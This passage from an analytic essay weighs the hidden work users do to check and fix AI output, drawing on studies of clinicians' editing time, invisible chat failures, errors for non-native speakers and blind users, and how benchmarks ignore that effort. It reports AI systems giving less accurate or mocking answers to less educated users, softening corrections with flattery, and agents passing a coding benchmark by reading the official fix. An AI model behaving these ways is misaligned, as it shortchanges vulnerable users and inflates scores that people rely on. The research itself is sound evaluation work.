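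An AI company may count follow-up messages as a good sign. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each with Claude, all from one week in January 2026. In 85.7% of them, users built on or refined earlier answers, which Anthropic treats as a sign of skill. But someone who revises a cover letter five times may end up with a better letter than she first had in mind, or just with the letter she asked for at the start. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare the final version with the first request.

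The same study found that when Claude produced something like a document, an app or code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the conversation. They may have trusted a polished result too readily, or checked it elsewhere by running the code or showing the document to a colleague.

Many users say nothing when an answer is bad. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used AI models to review 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. The models flagged failures in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. A company that looked only for clear complaints would have caught 12% of the failures.

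However, 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, so they could not include a complaint about the answer. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%, which is a better guide to how often users stay silent. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly after a poor answer. Satisfied users often leave abruptly too, so silence alone is little evidence of a poor answer. The finding therefore depends on the AI reviewer judging the answer correctly.

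To update the results, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user read the new answers, so this finding can't show how people react to today's assistants.

### Editing time in medical records

Hospitals' electronic record systems log how long clinicians spend reading and writing, so medicine is one of the few fields with direct measurements of editing time. An early study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, summarized in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, examined 10,679 replies to patients' messages. Doctors with access to GPT-4 drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and they wrote longer replies.

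*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* breaks the time down further. The table gives median seconds per message. (Medians don't add up to the median total.)

| How the clinician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| From an AI draft, at least 10% similar to the final reply | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| From an AI draft, less than 10% similar | 54 | 100 | 171 |

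Clinicians who used a draft spent 19 seconds longer reading and 14 seconds less writing than those who started from a blank page, with no significant difference in total time. Counting only writing time would have made the drafts appear to save time. But the clinicians chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for different kinds of messages.

Later evidence is similar. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 of AI-drafted replies. In trials in real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and the time savings were inconsistent. Even so, many clinicians felt less burdened.

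AI-written notes of appointments look more promising. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* compares record-system data on 92 clinicians for three months before and after they got software that listened to appointments and drafted the notes. Average time in notes fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment, which would save 18 minutes on a day with 20 patients. But time spent on records outside working hours didn't fall, and progress notes became about 5% longer, which gives the next reader slightly more to read.

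Measuring whether an AI assistant saves time requires knowing both how long its output takes to edit and how long the work takes without it. In *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, revising the AI's note took 15.2% of the consultation time. The researchers had to discard more than 80% of the recordings made without AI, mostly because they were incomplete, so they relied on a rough estimate that doctors normally spend 30% to 35% of a consultation at the keyboard. But keyboard time can include more than writing notes, so the net burden is uncertain.

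*Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* compares the time spent writing documentation with the time spent editing an AI's version, for 68 patients at an orthopaedic office. Writing took an average of 81 seconds and editing took 55. Average editing time fell by about a third, from 66 seconds in the morning to 45 in the afternoon, while writing time fell by only 9%. The afternoon drafts may have needed fewer corrections, or the doctor may have checked them less carefully after a long morning. Deciding between these explanations would require a count of the errors left in the notes.

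*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, and that omissions are especially hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. A doctor who finishes in 55 seconds may have had a short, accurate note to check or may have missed something. The review found few studies that measured the burden of editing.

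### Why corrections fall

Suppose the housing association's records show that caseworkers corrected 80 of the assistant's drafts in March and 40 in September. The invented figures below show four ways this could happen.

| | AI drafts | Drafts with an error | Corrected | Sent with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| September: better drafts | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
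| September: more trust | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| September: resignation | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| September: difficult letters written by hand | 800 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The log contains only the numbers of drafts and corrections. To find out whether the drafts improved, the association could check a random sample of the letters it sent against its rent accounts. In 200 letters, it would expect about two errors if the drafts had improved and about twelve if caseworkers were trusting the assistant too much.

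An audit can't show whether caseworkers missed the errors because they trusted the assistant, or noticed them and let them pass out of resignation, perhaps because the assistant kept making the same mistake. The same number of faulty letters goes out either way. The association could ask a few caseworkers, soon after they send a letter, whether they had wanted to change anything in it.

In the last row, caseworkers have stopped using the assistant for difficult letters, as some of the graduate students did for literature searches. The log shows a drop in drafts, but this could also be because the association had fewer letters to write, which could be checked against its outgoing post.

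Interpreting quick approvals requires comparing approval times across drafts of different lengths. Caseworkers who approve a simple repair confirmation in five seconds but take 40 seconds over an arrears letter are probably reading both, while those who take five seconds over each probably aren't reading the longer one. However, some may have checked the account before opening the draft, which only a wider record, such as METR's labelled screen recordings, would capture. But recording everything on a caseworker's screen exposes tenants' private information and may change how she works.

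The association could directly measure the share of errors its caseworkers catch by planting a few known ones. One planted error a month for each of its 200 caseworkers would easily be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 40%. The software would have to stop any letter that still contained a planted error before it reached a tenant. Caseworkers who knew about the test might check more carefully than usual, and finding the planted errors would add to their work.

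## Which users carry more of the burden

The housing association's caseworkers all use the same software and can look up the same rent accounts. People who use AI on their own differ much more. The AI makes more mistakes for some of them. Others get the same mistakes but take longer to catch them, and some can't check the output without another person's help.

In the table, four voters each get 100 chatbot answers. The English and Spanish error rates come from the voting tests, but the minutes are invented. Correcting an error takes ten minutes, and voters who check find every error.

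| Voter | Wrong answers | Minutes per check | Hours checking and correcting | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speaker | 12 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Spanish speaker | 18 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| English speaker with a slow connection | 12 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| English speaker who can't check | 12 | – | 0 | 12 |

The Spanish speaker gets 50% more wrong answers, which adds one hour of work. The voter with the slow connection takes twice as long over each check, which adds five hours, mostly spent checking answers that are right. When an AI is fairly accurate, a user's effort may therefore depend more on how easily she can check its answers than on how often they are wrong. The voter who can't check spends no time checking but acts on 12 wrong answers.

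### Answers that depend on who is asking

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether models answer less accurately when told that a user has little education or weak English. They put a short description of a user, usually invented, before multiple-choice questions and compared the models' accuracy with and without it. The models were GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small version of Llama 3, all far less capable than today's models.

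On 817 questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 were all less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. Accuracy fell most for users who were both. On 1,000 science questions the differences were smaller, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users wasn't statistically significant. Among highly educated users, country made almost no difference to the accuracy of GPT-4 or Llama 3, but Claude did worse for Iranians.

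Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of those to less educated users. After a refusal, the user has to try again or search elsewhere, and a mocking refusal adds a psychological burden.

One possible cause is training models on people's ratings. Raters who don't know a subject may prefer answers that confirm their beliefs, so a model could learn to give less educated users the answers they expect. Few people describe themselves before asking a science question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the user descriptions in their experiment may have exaggerated the effect. The experiment is more relevant to assistants that remember details about a user from earlier conversations.

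Later tests have had mixed results. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) varied the social details in questions about drug side effects. A small medical model was more accurate for people with less education or unstable housing than for postgraduates and people with private insurance, the opposite of the usual pattern. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) compared explanations that four models wrote for Indian and American students with different backgrounds. After correction for the number of tests, 209 of 928 comparisons were statistically significant. One measure was the school grade level of the explanation, which is hard to interpret because a simpler explanation may help some students but patronize others.

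The evidence on language is more consistent. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that models trained mostly on English make more errors in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. In one test, models did well on everyday questions about US culture and much worse on questions about Ethiopian culture in Amharic. The test varied both language and culture, so it can't separate their effects.

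In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate Chinese users' real requests for writing help into English at several levels of fluency, which kept the subject of each request roughly constant. The translations varied separately in content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. Then 34 open-weight models answered a sample of 5,000 requests, and another model scored the answers.

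Spelling and grammar mistakes in a request mostly didn't carry over into the answer, but weak organization and vocabulary did. Each step up a four-level scale in one aspect of fluency raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5, which adds up to 0.12 to 0.42 points from the lowest level to the highest. That gap is modest, but a person with weak English is likely to be behind in several aspects at once.

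A user who asks for help with an email because her English is poor may therefore get a worse email, and she is less able to notice its faults. Zhou and colleagues looked only at the first answer, so they didn't measure the extra turns and time a non-native speaker needs to catch up, which they argue are a burden in themselves. A translation model, rather than real learners, produced the differences in fluency, and the automatic scores agreed only moderately with human ones. A Chinese speaker might avoid the problem by writing the request in Chinese and asking for the email in English.

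### Knowing what to tell a chatbot

A fluent user can still leave out important facts. A medical trial led by the University of Oxford found a very large difference between how chatbots performed alone and how people performed when using them. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which carries the publisher's press release, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual resources, such as a search engine. Participants read medical scenarios, tried to identify the condition and chose what to do, such as calling a doctor or an ambulance.

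| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with chatbots did no better than the control group. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* describes them as worse at identifying conditions.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three difficulties. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, small changes in a question could produce very different answers, and the replies mixed good advice with bad, which participants struggled to tell apart. In one scenario, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Someone who mentions the night out but not how quickly the pain came on might get advice about hangovers.

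In heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, the computer scientist Ute Schmid calls the comparison with models alone somewhat misleading, because people experienced with language models probably wrote those queries. Her objection is fair if anyone takes 94.9% as the accuracy patients could expect. If she is right, much of the gap may come from the work of turning symptoms into a good question.

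Doctors normally draw out the relevant context by asking patients about their symptoms and history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the doctor's diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one finally accepted. A chatbot that only answers the question it is asked leaves patients to work out which details are relevant before they know what is wrong. That takes medical knowledge as well as time. A chatbot that asked the right questions first would do some of this work for them.

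The published averages don't show which lay people had the most trouble. The participants were also acting out scenarios, whereas real patients know more about how they feel but may be too ill or worried to describe it well. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at getting the necessary details from users. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial that compared AI help with ordinary internet searches, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. A trial of that size could compare groups of users as well as overall averages.

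### Corrections that users can miss

Users sometimes include a false belief in their question, and the assistant then has to correct it clearly enough for them to notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) tested seven models in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The simulated user was either a student looking for study materials or a professor looking for papers, and also stated something false, such as the wrong length for the sunspot cycle.

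The models objected to the false statement in 65.3% of their answers. Many objections were vague, such as calling a wrong statement an oversimplification. In 29.4% of all answers, the model combined an objection with praise or agreement, usually with the agreement first. When models objected in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba, most of their answers did so only indirectly.

The researchers then had 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rate false statements before and after reading an answer. Among English and German speakers, only explicit corrections reliably lowered their accuracy ratings. Even after an explicit correction, they rated the statement inaccurate less than half the time (46.7% in English and 43.8% in German), compared with about 29% after an indirect objection. The average answer was almost 47 lines long, with the objection in only two or three of them, so a reader looking for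 search terms could easily miss it.

By contrast, only answers that agreed first and then objected indirectly significantly changed Chinese speakers' ratings. Readers who are used to indirect criticism may recognize it more easily, although the Chinese participants were also more educated than the others. Corrections in Hindi and Yoruba are more indirect, but it isn't known whether speakers of those languages miss more of them. The researchers didn't test these speakers because the models' answers in Hindi and Yoruba didn't consistently sound natural. Unnatural answers may also take more effort to read.

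One remedy was to start the model's answer with "Wait a minute" and let the model continue. This made models object more often to false statements. Some also objected more often to true ones, and a user who receives a mistaken correction has another claim to check.

### The survey in Kenya and Nigeria

*Alignment Debt* tried to count the extra work people do when AI systems don't fit their language, culture or internet connection. Researchers at YUX Design asked 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, about their "challenges and/or concerns" with AI tools. They grouped the answers into four kinds of "debt", their term for this burden.

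| Category | Share of 385 users | Problems that users could select |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | 51.9% | Misunderstands accent or language; lacks cultural awareness; biased; judgmental or rude |
| Infrastructural | 43.1% | Needs a stronger internet signal; takes too long to load |
| Epistemic (to do with knowledge) | 33.8% | Wrong answers; misinformation; no sources or reasoning |
| Interaction | 14.0% | Difficulty with prompting or being understood |

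Each category can create its own kind of work. Someone whose accent confuses the system has to re-explain or speak unnaturally, while someone with a weak signal has to wait and try again. But the survey recorded only whether people selected a problem, so it can't show how much time they lost. People could also select a concern they had never experienced.

The survey's counts are hard to reconcile. All 385 people in the table had at least one of the four kinds of debt, but only because the researchers excluded six people who selected only a privacy problem and 20 who selected only "Other". Adding those 26 gives 411, the full sample, so everyone selected something. Yet the paper also states that 97.6% of the full sample, or about 401 people, reported a challenge. Both could be true if about ten people used "Other" to write that they had no problems.

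Out of all 411 people, the four shares fall to 48.7%, 40.4%, 31.6% and 13.1%. The problems are still common, but these figures don't show that every user has one.

The larger uncertainty is how well the sample represents the wider population. The researchers recruited through social media advertisements and through university and professional networks. About 95% of the sample was under 35, about 85% had education beyond secondary school and 79% used AI every day. The researchers expect the burden to be heavier in the wider population, which is plausible for people with weaker English or internet connections, but daily users also have more chances to run into problems. The survey began with 2,327 responses. The researchers excluded 66 from Ghana and Senegal because there were too few to analyse. They excluded another 1,850 without publishing a breakdown, although they describe removing duplicates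 and suspected fraud.

The survey also had no comparison group in a richer country, so it can't show that Kenyans and Nigerians have more trouble than Americans or Germans, though this is likely for slow connections. The differences between the two countries are also uncertain. Difficulty with prompting was more common in Kenya (17.4%) than in Nigeria (6.1%), but the Kenyan sample was younger and had fewer postgraduates.

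### Who checks, and with what

In the same survey, 84.6% of people said they checked AI output against another source, most often Google. Among those who reported an epistemic problem, 91.5% did so, compared with 80.8% of the others. The researchers interpret checking as a response to unreliable answers. That may be right, but people who check are also more likely to discover mistakes. In the full sample, 19.0% selected missing sources, the most common epistemic problem, and only 9.2% selected wrong answers, so the 91.5% figure describes a group that included more than just people who had caught the AI in an error.

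Other surveys have found far less checking. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online crowd workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, only 12 had cross-checked the information, while 30 had followed the advice. The difference may come partly from what the surveys asked, since someone who sometimes checks answers on Google can truthfully say she does in a survey about general habits, even if she accepted the last five answers without checking.

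*Alignment Debt* also reports that people with more kinds of problem consulted more sources.

| Kinds of problem | People | Share who check | Average sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 254 | 82.3% | 1.48 |
| Two | 103 | 88.3% | 1.64 |
| Three | 22 | 95.5% | 1.95 |
| Four | 6 | 66.7% | 3.50 |

The jump to 3.5 sources comes from a group of six people, only four of whom check at all. The researchers still found a positive trend without that group, but the average then rises only from 1.48 to 1.95. The correlation across the whole sample is 0.147, so the number of problems accounts for about 2% of the variation in how people rank by number of sources. The typical person with one, two or three kinds of problem consulted a single source.

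People with connection problems checked slightly less than others (80.7% compared with 87.2%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.33) and could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that checking uses the same weak connection, and conclude that some users lack the means to make up for a poorly fitting system. Their explanation makes sense, since in Huang and colleagues' model, doubling the burden of checking also doubles the reliability a person needs before checking is worthwhile.

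The time it takes to check an answer can depend on whom the user knows, as well as on their internet connection. The food-benefit applicant who planned to confirm a chatbot's answer by phone might have waited an hour on hold, while a friend who worked in the benefits office could have confirmed it in a minute.

### Checking a picture without seeing it

Blind people who use AI to describe photos face a more basic difficulty, because they can't compare the description with the picture. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks. Participants took photos, listened to descriptions and asked follow-up questions about things such as medicine labels, allergens and whether food was cooked.

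The initial descriptions were accurate, averaging 2.9 out of 3. But the app answered 22.2% of the 626 follow-up questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. Each participant therefore got about seven wrong answers in two weeks. When the questions involved text or graphics, 34.6% of answers contained an error. Some errors were small, such as giving a dose as 100 mg instead of 200 mg, which sounds just as plausible when read aloud.

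Participants nevertheless rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. In an earlier study by the same team, people had given an older captioning system 2.43 out of 4. The increase in trust was reasonable for the descriptions, which were much more accurate than the older system's. But the answers to follow-up questions were less reliable, and people often asked those questions because they needed an exact detail. All the participants were experienced with such apps, so beginners' trust in the answers might be higher or lower.

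*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) describes blind users who check in other ways, such as retaking a photo from another angle, running it through several apps, using touch or smell, or asking a sighted person. Context alone can let them reject a description that mentions an accordion in the kitchen, but it doesn't help them check the dose on a medicine label. A sighted helper may not be available, and asking one to read the label takes up the helper's time and means the user gives up some of their privacy.

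Aids designed for sighted users may not help blind users. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) points out that blind people can't use heatmaps, the coloured overlays on images that some AI systems provide as explanations. Highlighted text and flowcharts could cause the same problem unless a screen reader, software that reads a display aloud, can convey them.

Chen and colleagues built a tool that automates the comparison between apps. It has three models describe the same photo three times each, then summarizes where the nine descriptions agree and disagree. In a study, 15 blind and low-vision people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the tool as with a single description, and 14 of them preferred seeing the variations.

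The tool can reveal disagreement but not a mistake that every model makes. If each of the three models misread a dose in 20% of photos and their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong together in 0.8% of photos. But a blurred label or a curved bottle can mislead all of them, so the real figure would be higher. The tool also made people trust the descriptions less, which is useful when a claim is wrong but creates needless work when it is right. Listening to a summary also takes longer than listening to one description, though probably less time than running three apps.

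AI may still relieve these users of a much larger burden than it adds. Without it, many of them would have to wait for a volunteer, call a relative or do without the information. Someone who spends five minutes comparing descriptions of a letter may be much better off than someone who waits until the evening for a neighbour to read it.

### When less experienced people gain most

Inexperienced people can also gain a lot from AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 students. Students with a language model made the correct diagnosis their first choice 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model chose the correct diagnosis and none of the others did.

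Practising doctors gained much less in a different trial. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without, and physicians took 519 seconds per case with it and 565 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

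Experience may not explain the contrast, because these trials used different cases and scores, and the physicians had less room to improve than the students. Inexperience alone can't explain the students' gain either, because the lay people in the Oxford trial had even less experience and gained nothing. A medical student knows which symptoms to mention and can recognize an absurd suggestion. AI may help most when a person knows enough to describe a problem and judge the reply but not enough to solve it alone. All three results fit that explanation, but none of the trials tested it.

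Evidence from other work is mixed too. In Figma's trial, product managers saved far more time than designers. In Anthropic's coding records, when sessions ran into trouble, those by apparent novices were much more likely to end with no code written.

Gross and net burden can also rank the same two people differently, as in this invented example.

| Minutes on one task | Without AI | With AI | Of which checking | Net burden |
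|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced worker | 20 | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| Beginner | 90 | 40 | 25 | −50 |

The beginner spends five times as long checking as the experienced worker and saves ten times as much time. If her checks miss an error that takes someone an hour to fix, that cancels the time saved on the task. But she might have made a worse mistake working for 90 minutes without AI, as most of the medical students did when they had to make a diagnosis alone.

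## Whether helpfulness scores count the user's effort

The experienced worker and the beginner in the last example use the same assistant. It saves one of them five minutes and the other 50, but it would have a single score on a leaderboard. A helpfulness score is any number used to rate how useful an AI system is, such as a preference rating, a task pass rate or reported time saved. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose one. Most common scores measure the AI's output and include little of the work users do to get it and check it.

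| Score | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | Which of two outputs a rater prefers | Asking, re-explaining and the time spent checking |
| Pass rate | The share of tasks on which the output passes a test | All of the user's time, including the time to notice a failure |
| Satisfaction rating | How the user felt afterwards | Effort that didn't affect the feeling |
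| Reported time saved | The user's own estimate of net burden | Residual error and other people's time |

### Preferences, pass rates and satisfaction

In a preference comparison, a rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. Someone else has usually written the request, so the rater doesn't have to supply context or rephrase anything. The score also doesn't reflect how long she spends checking the answers. If she takes 20 minutes to find a mistake in one answer, the other gets one vote, the same as if she had spotted the mistake immediately.

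In *GDPval*, a study for OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare unlabelled work by AI models with work by human experts in the same occupation. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, did best, with 47.6% of its work rated at least as good as the expert's. It was particularly strong on formatting and layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. Someone who has to rely on the figures might have less to correct in a plainer but more accurate document, so the output graders prefer may not be the one that takes the least work to use.

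Benchmarks that report a pass rate often have no active user. The AI gets complete instructions and works until it stops, and then a program or a grader checks whether the result is right. Outside the benchmark, checking the result may be most of the user's work.

Some benchmarks run a model several times on each task and count the task as solved if any attempt passes. The test identifies the good attempt automatically, but a user has to review the attempts to find it. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts give a pass rate of 94%. A user who checked them one by one until she found a good one would review 1.9 on average, and in 6% of cases she would review all four without finding one.

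Pass rates can also overstate how often a user would get a working result. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that agents sometimes passed a coding benchmark by reading the official fix in the project's history. After the researchers removed that history and restricted internet access, the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, fell from 77.3% to 59.1% of 44 tasks at the highest setting they tested. A new bug has no official fix for the agent to find, so a user would have to notice and repair more failures than the higher figure suggests.

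Even an accurate pass rate is a poor guide to how much checking a better model saves. In percentage points, an improvement from 90% to 99% is ten times as large as one from 99% to 99.9%. In Lijo's model of checking, both can save a worker the same 11.5 minutes of checking per task, if errors take five minutes on average to find and an uncaught error wastes more than about 84 hours. If an uncaught error wastes less time than that, the worker stops checking before the pass rate reaches 99.9%, so the second improvement saves her less.

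Satisfaction ratings could reflect effort, since people who had to work hard for a result may be less pleased with it. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, studied people who used AI to plan trips, analyse tables, summarize research or make charts. They tested whether people rated longer conversations lower when the results were equally good. Only one of six ratings, overall satisfaction, reliably fell as conversations got longer, and the correlation was weak (−0.24). Ratings of the result's quality hardly changed (−0.04).

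People who made charts were more confident in their results after longer conversations (a correlation of 0.41), though an AI judge scored those results no higher. They may have mistaken effort for quality, or they may have spent part of the conversation checking the results, which would justify their confidence. A company that asked users only about their confidence could conclude that the assistant that took the most effort to use was its best.

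Reported time saved is the only one of these scores based on asking people directly about net burden. These reports can be inaccurate, and developers in METR's study reported a saving that their own recorded times contradicted. The result also depends on how researchers average the answers. Suppose one task takes 10 minutes by hand and 20 with AI, and another takes 100 by hand and 60 with AI. Averaging the ratios of AI time to manual time gives a slowdown of 30%. The geometric mean, which METR's type of regression estimates, gives a slowdown of about 10%. But the total time falls from 110 minutes to 80, a saving of 27%. Lijo recommends comparing totals, which is what an employer paying for the hours would want to know.

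### When the lower score saves more time

Suppose assistant A succeeds at 80% of tasks and takes 10 minutes of the user's time per task, including asking, waiting and checking. Assistant B succeeds at 85% but takes 25 minutes, perhaps because it asks more questions and writes longer answers. When either fails, the user spends 60 minutes redoing the task by hand.

A: 10 + 0.20 × 60 = 22 minutes

B: 25 + 0.15 × 60 = 34 minutes

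A leaderboard would rank B first, although A saves the user 12 more minutes per task. B's higher success rate avoids one failure in every 20 tasks, which saves an average of three minutes per task, but B takes 15 extra minutes on every task. B would be quicker only if redoing a failure took more than five hours.

This calculation assumes that the user notices every failure. Suppose instead that the shorter check catches only half of A's failures and the longer one catches 90% of B's. The user then redoes fewer tasks, so the average time falls to 16 minutes with A and about 33 with B. A looks even better than before, but it leaves ten faulty results in every 100 tasks, compared with 1.5 for B. If each faulty result takes someone more than about three hours and 20 minutes to fix, B saves time overall.

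### How GDPval prices review and redoing

GDPval partly accounts for users' time, which helpfulness scores usually neglect. Patwardhan and colleagues reported how often graders preferred each model's work, and also estimated how long an expert would take to get a usable result with the model's help. The tasks took an expert about seven hours on average. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86.

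In one scenario, the expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. Her expected time is

m + r + (1 − w)h

Here m is the time the model takes, r is the review time, w is the chance that the result is satisfactory and h is the time to do the task by hand. Trying the model saves time only if w is greater than (m + r)/h. If we ignore m, which is short in comparison, the threshold is 109/420, or about 26%, so an expert whose model succeeded on one task in five would finish sooner without it.

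With a model that succeeds half the time, the expected time is 109 + 210 = 319 minutes, so the expert works about 1.3 times as fast as she would alone. She would still have to review the output even if the model were perfect. Lijo calculates from GDPval's figures that reviewing every output limits GPT-5's possible speed-up to 3.6 times.

Using GPT-5 was an estimated 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast as having an expert work alone, including the time to review its output and redo work. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, figures that leave out review. Both sets of figures may be accurate, but someone deciding whether to use the model for work she has to check needs the estimate that includes review.

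In another scenario, the expert lets the model try several times before she gives up. With unlimited attempts and a 50% chance of success each time, she would need two reviews on average, or 218 minutes. But the attempts may not be independent. If one fails because the model misinterpreted the task, the next may fail for the same reason, and she spends another 109 minutes reviewing each further attempt.

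Even these estimates leave out some effort. Each task came with all its context, and with up to 17 reference files in the published set, so nobody had to work out what the model needed to know. Patwardhan and colleagues note that working this out often takes effort in practice, and that models did worse in an experiment that gave them less context. The calculation also depends on how well the reviewer can tell good work from bad. In GDPval, human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so one expert may accept work that another would send back.

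The estimates may also overstate effort because they include the time for the expert to redo the whole task after a rejection. If a seven-hour report has one wrong table, she would probably just fix the table.

Timing people directly avoids some of these assumptions. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) times experts working with AI on tasks from GDPval, including their setup, monitoring, review, corrections and waiting. It separates active time from waiting time in every turn. On individual tasks, experts could take longer with AI than without it. But different people worked in the two conditions, so a slower time on one task may reflect the person rather than the AI.

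### A price for checking answers at BMW

A company can put the same ideas into a single price per correct answer. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier et al., 2026) does this for BMW, using questions about car manuals and quality problems. It starts from an existing measure, cost of pass, which divides the cost of generating an answer by the chance that it is correct. If an answer costs two cents and is right half the time, a correct answer costs four cents on average. Cost of pass assumes that users try again until they get a correct answer and that recognizing one adds nothing to the cost.

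Sturm and colleagues added the cost of checking each answer and let users give up and find the answer by hand. Their formula is

cost = [G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)] / [1 − R(1 − S)]

G is the cost of generating an answer, V the cost of checking it and H the cost of finding it by hand. S is the chance that the answer is correct, and R is the chance that the user tries again after a failure. Finding an answer by hand is assumed to cost $1, and checking one $0.10.

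On the quality questions, one model without access to BMW's documents cost an expected $1.43 per answer, so employees would have been better off ignoring it. Giving models relevant documents lowered the total cost because people had less to redo, but it made each answer more expensive to generate, so a buyer who compared only generation costs would have chosen the wrong system.

The formula implies a threshold like GDPval's. Using the AI is cheaper than working by hand only if S is greater than (G + V)/H, whatever the value of R. If an answer costs one cent to generate, the threshold at BMW's assumed prices is 11%. Below that threshold, retrying raises the average cost. With a 5% success rate, a user who gives up on the AI after one failure pays $1.06 on average, while one who retries after 80% of failures pays $1.25.

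The threshold is so low because Sturm and colleagues assumed that checking an answer takes a tenth as long as finding one. If checking took half as long, the AI would have to be right more than half the time. Measuring that ratio for a company's own staff could therefore matter more than a few extra points of accuracy. In the study, an AI judge decided which answers were correct. The formula, like GDPval's, assumes that the user's own check is always right.

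### Charging for messages

Several 2026 benchmarks charge for interaction itself. Imai and colleagues measure the cost of a conversation in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write:

cost = user's tokens + 0.5 × AI's tokens

Imai and colleagues count each of the AI's tokens as half of one of the user's when measuring effort, because people read faster than they write. To calculate a productivity score, they convert quality and effort into standard deviations from the average for that task, then subtract effort from quality. A travel plan one standard deviation better than average that took average effort scores 1, as does an average plan that took one standard deviation less effort than average.

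Among travel-planning sessions with top marks for quality, cost varied about 71-fold, from 854 to 60,324. A benchmark that measured only quality would score these sessions equally. But the travellers may have wanted different kinds of help, and they may have enjoyed some of the longest conversations.

More conversation also went with better results in some tasks and worse results in others. The correlation between the amount of conversation and quality was 0.55 for summaries of research and −0.48 for charts. A fixed penalty for long conversations would therefore generally be a mistake, so Imai and colleagues compare sessions only within the same task.

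In the most productive quarter of sessions, the AI asked probing questions in 44% of its turns, compared with 27% in the least productive quarter. Users also repaired fewer misunderstandings in the productive sessions, 0.22 per session compared with 0.83. Imai and colleagues suggest that an AI can save users work by asking early. That is plausible, but the productivity score favours short conversations, which leave less room for repairs. The AI also asked about 1.8 questions per session in both groups, so much of the gap between 44% and 27% comes from the productive sessions having fewer turns. Imai and colleagues recommend an experiment to test whether early questions help.

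### Charging for attention

When an agent works for an hour, its user is probably doing something else, and each question interrupts her. Chen and Chen (2026), in *JarvisBench*, tested an AI intermediary that watches other agents work and decides when to ask the user for a decision. They score each project out of 100 and calculate

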